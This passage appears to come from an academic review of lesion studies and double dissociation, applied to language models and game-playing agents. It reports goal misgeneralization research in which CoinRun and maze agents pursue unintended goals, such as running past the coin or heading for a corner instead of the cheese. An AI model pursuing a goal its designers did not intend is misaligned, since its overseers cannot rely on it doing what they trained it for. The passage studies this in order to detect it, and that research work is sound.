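Removing Q alone lowers the score by 5 points, but removing it when P is already missing raises the score from 20 to 60. The Shapley value of Q is the average of its two effects, (5 − 40) / 2 = −17.5, and that of P is (70 + 25) / 2 = 47.5. The two values add up to 30, the difference between the intact system and one with neither part. Q's negative value suggests that interference from Q may cause most of the 70-point loss after P is removed.

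Eight parts, each either intact or lesioned, give 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Zavaglia and colleagues had data from only 148 stroke patients, whose damage was nearly always on one side of the brain, so they trained a program to predict the missing scores. Researchers can test all 256 combinations directly in a neural network with eight candidate parts.

### How the kind of damage changes the deficit

Early studies found that cutting connections, removing units and adding noise to weights had much the same effect, and later researchers often assumed that the choice of method did not matter. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, tested this assumption on a network that links the names, descriptions and appearances of 48 things through a central hub. They wanted to know whether damage would make animals or man-made objects harder to name. They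 trained 20 copies of the network on each of two sets of data and damaged each copy ten times at every level of severity.

| Damage | First training set | Second training set |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | No difference | Man-made objects worse |
| Adding noise to weights | Animals worse | Animals worse, by less |
| Removing hub units | Animals slightly worse | Man-made objects slightly worse |
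| Shrinking all weights | Animals worse | Man-made objects worse |

With the second training set, cutting random connections and adding noise to the weights had opposite effects. Both kinds of damage applied to the whole network, so the difference can't be due to one lesion hitting a part for animals and the other a part for man-made objects. Guest and colleagues trace it to statistical properties of the training data, such as how many features the items had and how often the same features occurred together. The opposite effects were small, and the comparisons were between kinds of objects within each network, so the results don't establish the kind of crossover Shallice required.

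These results also count against an earlier proposal that two brain diseases impair knowledge differently because one disconnects neurons and the other distorts their signals. Simulations had supported this proposal, but Guest and colleagues could reproduce the pattern with only one of their two training sets. In a different network that carried out routine sequences of actions, every kind of damage except shrinking the weights had equivalent effects. Researchers therefore can't know in advance whether the kind of damage they simulate will matter.

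The safest course is to use the same kind of damage for both halves of a double dissociation, and then repeat the experiment with another kind. Otherwise, a lesion that appears to remove a goal and one that appears to remove a skill may differ only in how the researchers made them. The choice of ablation method raises the same problem in today's large networks.

### Double dissociation as the best explanation

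Davies treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, so counterexamples like these do not make it worthless. Computer models have given neuropsychologists more explanations to compare, but a double dissociation still supports separate parts if it is much more likely with them than without them.

Bayes' theorem shows how much support it gives. Let T₂ be the theory that two tasks have separate routes, T₁ the theory that they share one, and DD the observed double dissociation. Then

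P(T₂ | DD) / P(T₁ | DD) = [P(DD | T₂) / P(DD | T₁)] × [P(T₂) / P(T₁)].

The first ratio on the right is the strength of the evidence, and the second is how plausible the theories were beforehand.

Davies gives an example with invented probabilities, in which a brain has two locations and each of two patients has a lesion in one of them. If the two tasks share a route, the chance of a double dissociation is 0.001. If the tasks have separate routes, two arrangements are equally likely. If both routes are spread over the whole brain, the chance is again 0.001. If each route has its own location, the chance is 0.1 when the patients have lesions in different places and 0 when they have them in the same place.

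A researcher who does not know where the lesions are treats them as equally likely to be in the same place or in different places. If the separate routes have separate locations, the chance is then 0.05, and the average over the two possibilities for separate routes is (0.001 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.0255. Dividing by 0.001 gives a ratio of 25.5 in favour of separate routes. If a scan shows that the lesions are in different places, the average becomes (0.001 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.0505 and the ratio rises to 50.5. Even then, if a shared route was 100 times as plausible as separate routes beforehand, it remains about twice as plausible afterwards.

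Knowing the locations helps only if both patients have the same functions in the same places. If the two routes were as likely as not to have swapped places in one of the patients, the ratio would fall back to 25.5. In artificial networks, researchers can ensure that the locations match by lesioning two copies of the same trained network. They lose this advantage if they compare two networks trained from different starting weights, because the same function may end up in different units.

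Chater is more sceptical of double dissociation as a general method, but he agrees that data from damaged systems can help choose between particular theories. Even a single dissociation can help if one of the theories can't account for it. A patient known as WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones, and Bullinaria's single-route reading networks never showed this pattern however he damaged them.

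Varying the size of a lesion can test whether a part serves only one task or serves both but matters more to one. Coltheart's program can lose its entire look-up route and still read invented words, because reading them never depended on that route. In Plaut's network, removing the whole direct pathway would cut the letters off from the meanings, so concrete words would fail along with abstract ones. Researchers could apply the same test to the coin-fetching agent in the first worked example by enlarging the lesion that abolished its preference for coins. If the damaged part serves only the goal, the agent should still reach its assigned targets in the mazes after the whole part is removed. If its maze scores collapse, the smaller lesion damaged something that both functions need.

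## Lesions that separate one skill from another in trained networks

Researchers don't know beforehand which parts of a language model with billions of weights do what, so they have to find candidate parts before they can lesion them. They have mostly used this approach to separate one skill from another, such as grammar from physical reasoning. Separating goals from competence will require the same methods and involve the same problems.

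### Four kinds of skill in six language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks. Eight tasks tested language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine reasoning about physical objects and nine reasoning about people. Brain scans link these four domains to different networks of regions in humans, although many of the individual tasks have not been tested in a scanner.

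Every item is a pair of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To find the neurons that matter for a task, Han and colleagues gave each neuron i the score

attribution(i) = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × gᵢ.

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activation on the original question and zᵢ′ its activation on the alternative. The gradient gᵢ measures how much a small change in the activation would shift the model towards the original answer. A neuron with activations of 3 and 1 and a gradient of 0.5 scores 1. It would score 0 if it responded equally to both questions or if the answer did not depend on it. The score estimates the effect of resampling the neuron, and researchers can compute it for all neurons at once. Han and colleagues added up the scores over a task's items and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

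They then lesioned the neurons they had found with one task and tested the model on another. Neurons chosen for their effect on a task are bound to affect that task, so only other tasks provide a real test. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 when they came from different domains.

| Domain | Loss from lesions in the same domain | Loss these lesions cause in other domains | Loss from lesions in other domains |
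|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language and formal reasoning show the crossover that Shallice's definition requires, with large losses in one domain and small ones in the other. The evidence is weaker for social reasoning, where the difference between the losses was not statistically significant. The overall average of 25.9 depends heavily on formal reasoning, because its many tasks supply 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. If the four domains counted equally, the average would be about 19.

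Han and colleagues lesioned the neurons by resampling their activations from the alternative question. If a model working on 86 + 15 receives activations from 86 + 16 and answers 102, it has added correctly but used the wrong number. So the loss shows that these neurons carry the information that determines the answer, but not necessarily that the model can no longer add. They repeated the experiment in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with mean and zero ablation, which remove the information without supplying a wrong answer.

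| Neurons ablated | Same domain: resampling | Same domain: mean | Same domain: zero | Other domains: resampling | Other domains: mean | Other domains: zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Physical | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The pattern is the same with all three methods, but losses within a domain are much smaller when the ablation only removes information. For physical reasoning, mean ablation reduced performance by 1.8 points in the same domain and 0.6 points elsewhere. This small difference is weak evidence for separate parts.

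Larger lesions were less selective. In the same model, resampling the top 0.05% of neurons lowered scores by an average of 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 elsewhere, while resampling the top 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6. The larger lesion may have included neurons that had little to do with the original task, so this result doesn't show that the original neurons serve several tasks.

In an open-ended test, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the model's language neurons to zero, it got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. Zeroing its physical reasoning neurons instead left its sentences grammatical but made it get the physics wrong. The result illustrates a double dissociation, but it comes from a single question, and the lesions covered the top 5% of neurons.

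Tasks in the same domain also have similar wording, so the neurons might respond to a type of prompt instead of performing a type of reasoning. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by how many neurons they shared and scored how well the groups matched the four domains, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78, while the best of four measures of prompt similarity scored 0.39. Similar wording therefore explains some of the grouping but probably not all.

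They also tested GPT-2, a much smaller model that can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks, and found no clear separation between the three kinds of reasoning. This control is weaker than it seems because GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher for both questions in a pair, leaving little difference for the attribution method to trace.

### Shared parts and shared abilities

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) reached a less clear-cut result. They compared tasks about the form of language, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", with tasks that require knowledge or reasoning, such as naming the capital of France. For each task, in each of five models with 2 to 8 billion weights, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.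 A circuit is a small set of components and connections that can do the task when all other activations are replaced with those from a different input.

If the models had a single language system, circuits for different language tasks should share many connections. Hanna and colleagues measured this overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The median overlap was 0.15 for pairs of language tasks, 0.11 for pairs of knowledge or reasoning tasks, and 0.11 for mixed pairs. Circuits for language tasks therefore overlapped only slightly more with each other than with circuits for the other tasks.

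The second measure was whether the circuit for one task could do another. If m is the whole model's score on the second task, m₀ its score when every activation comes from the other input, and m_C the score with only the first task's circuit working normally, the circuit's faithfulness is

F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀).

A circuit that does the second task as well as the whole model scores 1, and one that contributes nothing scores 0. Language circuits had a median score of 0.11 on other language tasks, and knowledge and reasoning circuits had a median of 0.14 on each other's tasks. Across the two groups, the median was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could do them, the language tasks formed their own cluster. The separation was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections.

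The measures give different results because overlap counts every connection equally, while faithfulness depends on how much each one contributes. Suppose two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, so their overlap is 20 / 180 = 0.11. The first circuit will do fairly well at the second task if those 20 account for most of the performance on it, but will fail if they only perform general processing that every task needs. Hanna and colleagues found such general connections in the circuits for every task, mostly between the layers' feed-forward blocks.

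Overlap is also lower when circuits differ in size. The circuit for matching verbs to subjects averaged 0.71% of the model's connections, and the circuit for remembering the colours of objects averaged 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only about 0.24.

Faithfulness is therefore the better guide to whether two tasks use the same mechanism, though a circuit can score well because it leaves out components that would have worked against the answer. On this measure, a typical language circuit recovered only about a tenth of the performance on another language task, so the evidence for a common language mechanism is modest.

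Some of the disagreement with Han and colleagues probably comes from how many parts each study counted. With the top 0.05% of neurons, the overlap in Han and colleagues' models was 12.8% within a domain and 2.4% across domains. With the top 5%, it was 14.1% and 10.2%, much like Hanna and colleagues' result. The most important neurons seem to be specialised, and a larger number of less important ones seem to serve many tasks.

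### Lesioning directions instead of neurons

Both studies lesioned neurons or connections. Saha and colleagues asked whether functions that share all their neurons might still occupy separate subspaces.

Two functions can be separable along directions in activation space that run diagonally to the individual neurons. Suppose function A depends on the sum of two neurons' activations and function B on the difference. If the activations are 7 and 3, the sum is 10 and the difference is 4. Setting either neuron to zero changes both values and disrupts both functions. Replacing the activations with 2 and −2 removes A but spares B, because the sum becomes zero while the difference stays at 4.

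To find such directions, Saha and colleagues multiplied the network's activations h by a matrix Q and divided the result into three blocks, one for each of the two functions and one for everything else. To lesion a function, they set its block to zero and multiplied the result by the inverse of Q to return to ordinary activations. They tried one type of matrix that only reorders the neurons, one that rotates the axes, and one that can also stretch the axes and change the angles between them.

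They measured the result with a double-dissociation index. Let s₁ and s₂ be the losses on the two tasks from the lesions meant to impair them, and c₁ and c₂ the losses on the same tasks from the other lesion. Then

index = max(min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0).

The coin-fetching agent in the first worked example lost 40 and 45 points on the intended tests and 2 on each of the others, so its index is 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38. Any positive index meets Shallice's definition, because each intended loss is then larger than the loss the other lesion causes on the same task. Scores can also meet the definition when the index is 0, for example when s₁ and s₂ are 0.50 and 0.20 and c₁ and c₂ are 0.30 and 0.10.

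The networks had 256 neurons and had learned 11 simple tasks. In one task, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another it had to report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used the softplus function to turn each neuron's input into its output, and others used tanh.

| Unit of damage | Index, softplus network | Index, tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, ranked by how much they varied in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
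| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Most neurons in the softplus network specialised in one task, so ordinary lesions separated the two tasks. In the tanh network, most neurons served both, and even a search for the best way to divide them raised the index to only 0.08.

Saha and colleagues also trained ten networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. General linear subspaces of 15 dimensions separated the two judgements, with an index of 0.28, but neurons and rotated subspaces did not. For comparison, the researchers found the single direction that best predicted the motion signal, and another for colour. Each direction explained about three quarters of the variation in its signal, but deleting either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Predicting a signal from a direction therefore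 doesn't show that the network uses that direction, and the same would apply to a direction that predicts an agent's goal.

### Could the search create the separation?

A flexible enough search might find two subspaces that look separate in any network. Saha and colleagues trained each matrix so that its first block contained enough information to do the first task and its second block enough to do the second. This training goal didn't directly reward a double dissociation, but during training they kept the version that did best on a rough measure of selective damage, so the search still favoured the result they were looking for.

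They measured the final index on 500 new trials of each task, which answers the objection that the matrix had merely fitted chance features of the trials used to find it. The objection that a flexible matrix can divide almost anything remains, because a division the search imposed on the network could work equally well on new trials.

Their other controls address this. In the motion and colour networks, the index averaged 0.26 for the learned matrices, 0.0009 for randomly oriented matrices that stretched the activations by the same amounts, and 0.01 for matrices trained on shuffled answers. The shuffled-answer control is a fairly easy test to pass, because shuffling leaves no real function for the search to find.

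A better control is a pair of real tasks that share a computation. In one such pair, the network compared two stimuli either at once or after a delay. In another, it compared them with or without a second set of stimuli to ignore. Saha and colleagues took the best result from all the settings they tried, and the index still never exceeded 0.052 for either pair. They chose the 0.47 the same way, so the comparison is fair. Each task had its own cue, so the lesions that produced the 0.47 could have deleted the cue and left the skill intact. However, the tasks in the pairs that didn't separate also had different cues.

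The researchers studied larger vision and language models without lesioning them. They checked, for example, whether sentences close together in one subspace had similar grammar and sentences close together in another had similar meanings. The results show that the information is separable, but not that the model's skills would fail separately.

### Searching for a particular deficit

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for lesions that would make a language model speak like a person with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, broken phrases, and people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The researchers trained a classifier on patients' retellings of *Cinderella* and instructions for making a sandwich, then used it to choose which attention heads to disable.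 Attention heads move information between positions in the text.

The search disabled each head alone and ranked the heads by how aphasic the classifier judged the model's answer. It then disabled heads cumulatively in that order until the classifier gave the target type a probability above 50%, and restored any heads it could without losing the effect. The researchers tried this on seven models, two stories and three targets (Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia or aphasia of any kind), and found a suitable lesion for 38 of the 42 combinations.

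If the Broca lesion impairs grammar and the Wernicke lesion impairs sense, the result resembles a double dissociation. But a model with only 100 heads has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of heads to disable, and a guided search can find rare deficits among them much faster than random lesions like Plunkett and Bandelow's. If the search would probably succeed whether or not the two functions had separate parts, its success is hardly evidence either way.

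The key test is whether the deficit persists in answers the search did not use. The Broca and Wernicke lesions produced their intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts, although they did damage the models' language generally. On short questions about comprehension and repetition, the models' median score fell from 8.5 out of 15 to 4. The two lesions for the same model and story also overlapped heavily, sharing a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion and three times as many heads overall as chance would predict.

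These lesions therefore don't show that the models have separate parts for grammar and meaning. Han and colleagues provide better evidence because they chose neurons using one task and measured the damage on others. A useful control would be to run the aphasia search on a deficit that nobody expects to have its own circuit, such as never using words that begin with "b". If the search succeeded just as often, its success with aphasia would be little evidence of separate circuits.

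The same researchers had better results with steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They made one direction from the difference between the activations for speech from people with Broca's aphasia and speech from healthy people, and another in the same way for Wernicke's aphasia. Two experts then labelled the steered models' answers to new prompts. After Broca steering, at least one expert called 44 of 76 answers Broca-like and 9 Wernicke-like. After Wernicke steering, the counts were 13 and 44 of 77.

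The two directions had opposite patterns of effects on the two skills, even though they were nearly parallel. But steering adds something to the activations, whereas a lesion removes something, so a direction that makes a model produce ungrammatical text may not be one the model normally uses to produce grammatical text.

### Do damaged models resemble patients?

Researchers disagree about whether damaged language models make the same pattern of errors as patients with aphasia. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, set weights to zero in five models with about a billion weights each and scored 112,426 of their outputs for signs of aphasia. Every symptom they looked for appeared, but in proportions largely unlike those of patients. By contrast, *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that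 particular kinds of damage to a picture-naming model could reproduce the complete error profiles of individual stroke patients.

The two findings are compatible because Roll and colleagues compared the whole range of symptoms after many lesions, while the picture-naming study tested whether some form of damage matches a given patient. A match is easier to find when there are many forms of damage to choose from, as in the guided search for aphasia.

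*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test of whether a damaged model and 88 patients had trouble naming the same pictures in a set of 175. The model produces words from fragments of text and has no system for assembling sounds, so the researchers predicted that its errors would match patients' errors of meaning but not two types of error that depend on sound. The correlations between model and patients were 0.32 to 0.50 for six of the eight types of response, including correct names, but only 0.11 and 0.08 for the two sound-based types, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

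The successful prediction counts against the idea that any damage produces aphasia-like errors, but some pictures may just be harder for both people and models to name. A network could also have separate parts for two skills without dividing them as the brain does, so whether it is modular and whether it resembles patients are separate questions.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, compared random lesions with lesions of the same size to components associated with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. The targeted lesions caused a more systematic, aphasia-like decline, so the amount of damage alone does not explain it. But the study's main measure combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into a single score, which can show how severe a deficit is but not whether two lesions spare different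 abilities.

### Activations outside their normal range

A lesion can also impair a skill without touching any part specific to it. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking three neurons in a model with 72 billion weights turned its answers to simple factual questions into garbled characters and broken syntax. A model that can no longer produce intelligible text will fail every test that requires a written answer, so this result isn't enough to conclude that the three neurons controlled language.

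Hanna and colleagues point to a likely cause of such failures. A few neurons in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and even storing those neurons imprecisely can ruin performance. The rest of the network has learned to work with these large values, so zeroing them is especially disruptive. Hanna and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier study in which AlKhamissi and colleagues identified language neurons by comparing activations on sentences and on lists of nonwords. Neurons with very large activations are likely to differ greatly in this comparison, and zeroing them would harm the model whatever their function.

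Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean can also produce an abnormal value. If the activation is always either 0 or 10, for example, it never equals its mean of 5. Even resampling, which substitutes activations recorded on another input, can produce an unusual combination in which some neurons respond to one question and the rest to another.

Testing unrelated skills can help detect whether a lesion has pushed activations far outside their normal range, because that should disrupt those skills as well. In Han and colleagues' experiment, zeroing a domain's neurons lowered performance in other domains by at most 0.7 points, so a general disruption cannot explain the larger losses within the domain. An experiment on goals needs the same check, because an agent that stops collecting coins after a lesion may have lost its goal or may be unable to use the altered activations.

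### Compensation for lost parts

Later parts of a network can hide the damage from a lesion. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* cites earlier work reporting that most attention heads in language models can be removed with little loss of performance. Some of this is redundancy, where several heads were already doing the same job before the lesion. In other cases, a later part changes its output to compensate for the lesion, as in the models that judged whether statements were true.

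Suppose a signal of 10 favours the right answer and a later component subtracts 40% of the signal it receives. The intact network's total is 10 − 4 = 6. A lesion that halves the signal reduces the total to 5 − 2 = 3. The lesion removes 5 units of signal, but the total falls by only 3 because the later component now subtracts 2 instead of 4.

A lesion can create a false dissociation if the network compensates for it more on one task than on another. Suppose a lesion removes 5 units of signal from each of two tasks. If the network compensates on the first task but not on the second, the second loses all 5 units and the first seems relatively spared. Another lesion, with different compensation, could produce the reverse. The two lesions would then form a double dissociation even though each removed the same amount of signal from both tasks.

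Researchers can test for this by recording the later components' activations in an intact run and holding them at those values after the lesion. In the example, the later component would keep subtracting 4, so the total would fall from 6 to 1, the full loss of 5.

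## Game-playing agents that pursue the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a network acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for some outcomes. Training adjusts its weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely. The reward often fits more than one goal. If two outcomes always occur together during training, agents that pursue either one receive the same reward, and only a test that separates the outcomes can show which one an agent has learned to pursue.

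Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran such a test on the video game CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022, first released in 2021). The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, which is the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it usually ran past the coin to the end.

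Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Even the original agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin were invisible, so the coin had some influence on its behavior.

The same thing happened in other games. In one maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line later chose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line 89% of the time, which is a mistake only relative to what the designers intended. In another maze, an agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half of them.

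### Agents and devices

An agent that misses the coin may also have lost its skills. To distinguish the two failures formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. According to one explanation, the system is an agent pursuing some reward function R. According to the other, it is a device, which follows a fixed rule d for responding to what it observes and pursues nothing. Since nobody knows which reward function or which rule applies, each explanation averages over all the candidates:

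p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices d

These averages are the agent mixture and the device mixture. The weights η give each candidate's plausibility before the trajectory is observed. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system earns little of the intended reward in a new environment and its trajectories there are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture.

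Suppose a system takes ten steps across an open grid of 400 squares and stops in a corner. If every square is equally likely to be the goal, and an agent seeking that corner would take this exact path with probability 0.1, the path's probability under the agent mixture is at least 0.1 / 400 = 0.00025. If the device mixture contains only a device that picks one of four moves at random at each step, the path's probability under that mixture is (1/4)¹⁰, or about 0.000001. The path is therefore at least roughly 260 times as probable under the agent mixture.

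The researchers tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They used scripted paths instead of trained networks, so they knew the right answer for each path.

| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
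| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Smaller numbers in the middle columns mean more probable paths. The definition classified all four correctly, but the result depends on which agents and devices are included. The devices in this test could sense only the type of square directly in front of them. A device that could also sense its position might follow a rule that leads to the old goal from every square, and the result would then depend on how much weight such rules get. The test also assumed that all agents head for their goals apart from some random moves, which excludes the perverse planners that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

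Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the mixtures are too hard to compute in large environments, so for CoinRun they instead measured how often agents died or got stuck. They did this only on levels like those in training, and an agent might be less skilled on the altered levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a better check, which also scores agents on the unintended goal in levels where the two goals conflict. An agent that scores well on the unintended goal must have kept enough skill to pursue it. In the paper's version of the game with keys and chests, those levels have at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys is probably over-collecting them.

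### The actor and the critic

The CoinRun agent has two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from the current state. During training, the critic's estimates help determine which of the actor's actions to reinforce. The same layers process the image for both outputs.

Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent seeking the states the critic rated highest should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases. The actor therefore seems to have learned to move right, while the critic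 learned to assign high value to touching the wall.

Training episodes ended at the coin, so the agent had never been beyond the wall. The critic's lower estimates there may only reflect unfamiliar images, and the actor may have kept pressing right out of habit, which would make it more like a device than an agent. Starting the agent beyond the wall, with the rest of the level to its left, would help test this. It should turn back if it is seeking the end of the level, but not if it moves right out of habit.

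The mismatch resembles Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (Campero, 2024) summarises a proposal by Richard Holton and Berridge that liking works like a critic and wanting like an actor. On that reading, the CoinRun agent "likes" the wall but "wants" to go right.

But the comparison between liking and the critic fails on timing, because liking is a reaction to a reward the animal is already receiving, while a critic predicts future reward. Campero notes that liking tends to concern immediate experience and wanting the long-run consequences of a choice, yet in the CoinRun agent the critic estimates the long run. The closest equivalent of liking is the 10 points for the coin, which come from the game, not the network. Campero also reports Peter Dayan's alternative, which treats liking as a quick,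 provisional estimate of long-run worth. That brings liking closer to a critic, but makes it partly a prediction rather than only a reaction.

Lesions would also affect the agent and the rats differently. A trained CoinRun agent no longer uses its critic, so removing the critic would not change its moves, whereas rats that lose liking through damage to the ventral pallidum also stop eating. The actor contains both the agent's skill at jumping and dodging and whatever determines its destination, so removing it would eliminate both. Removing dopamine, by contrast, left the rats' taste reactions and grooming intact. Any division between goal and competence in this agent must therefore lie within the layers that produce its actions, not between actor and critic.

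### Eleven channels that track cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, a mouse that learned to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. After training, when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

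The researchers analysed about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The researchers could predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. This distance affected the mouse's choice even when the number of steps was the same. Because of the walls, straight-line distance is useless for planning an efficient route, so the mouse seems to have been attracted to the cheese by its visual closeness alone.

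About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues identified by eye 11 channels whose high values marked the cheese's position. They then resampled these channels, replacing their activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, resampling should affect the agent's behavior only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. In tests on 200 mazes, resampling changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place.

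A control with randomly chosen channels gives less clear results. The measure is the average change in the mouse's move probabilities over all open squares in 30 mazes.

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese was elsewhere. But about 70% of their effect remained when the cheese was in the same place, so either they carry other information too or the replacement disturbs the network. As Mini and colleagues point out, this average effect doesn't distinguish many small changes from a few large ones at important squares, which may be why the result at the forks is clearer.

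The researchers could also redirect the mouse by changing only one of the layer's 32,768 activations. When they set one value in channel 55 to +5.5, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went towards the corresponding part of the maze. They measured this control as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step along the path to a chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 after editing channel 55 and 0.695 after editing all 11 channels. At those probabilities, the mouse would go straight to a target ten squares away only about 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, respectively. It was harder to steer the mouse to squares far from its usual route to the top right. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of finding cheese.

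### Blind to the cheese or indifferent to it

Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but the channels carry the location of the cheese, which a system could need whether or not it pursues cheese. If damage to them makes the mouse walk past the cheese, the mouse may have become indifferent to cheese, which would be a change of goal, or it may have become unable to detect it. The redirection experiments are ambiguous in the same way, because a false signal that there is cheese in the bottom left corner would send the mouse there without changing what it seeks.

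Another of their experiments probably did cause blindness. They recorded the activations A at the starting square with the cheese present and again with it removed, and called the difference the cheese vector. They then subtracted this vector while the mouse was in the maze. At the starting square, the result is

A(with cheese) − [A(with cheese) − A(without cheese)] = A(without cheese).

When the mouse is at the starting square, subtracting the vector gives the later layers exactly what they would have received from a maze without cheese. Elsewhere the match is only approximate, because the vector was computed at the starting square. In two of the mazes shown, the mouse behaved as if the cheese were hidden, but in a third it did not. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. Mini and colleagues conclude that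 subtracting the vector probably removes the mouse's ability to see cheese at that location.

Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork, but adding it had no effect. If the vector represented how strongly the mouse sought cheese, adding it should have made the mouse choose cheese more often. A vector that signalled the presence of cheese might have no effect when added, because the mouse could already see the cheese.

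This mouse may have no preference for cheese separate from its representation of where the cheese is. Similarly, a navigation unit that always drove to the nearest petrol station would need petrol stations marked on its map, but it would not need a destination field. Deleting a mark would change where the car went, but there would be no further fact about whether the unit had lost the station's location or its preference for going there. Location and preference can be separated only in an agent that also uses the cheese's location for something else.

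An experiment could give it one. Researchers would train a mouse on mazes with coloured borders. A blue border means that cheese earns reward. A red border means that cheese earns nothing, but its position, behind a barrier at the top or bottom of the maze, indicates which of two exits does. A third kind of maze contains only a visible gem. After a lesion, the three possible deficits should look different:

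| Deficit | Finds cheese (blue border) | Uses cheese as a signpost (red border) | Finds the gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind to cheese | No | No | Yes |
| Indifferent to cheese | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unable to navigate | No | No | No |

The network might learn to detect cheese separately for each border. Damage to one of these detectors would then look like indifference to the cheese. A failure to detect the cheese is a less likely explanation if the damaged part carries no information about where the cheese is.

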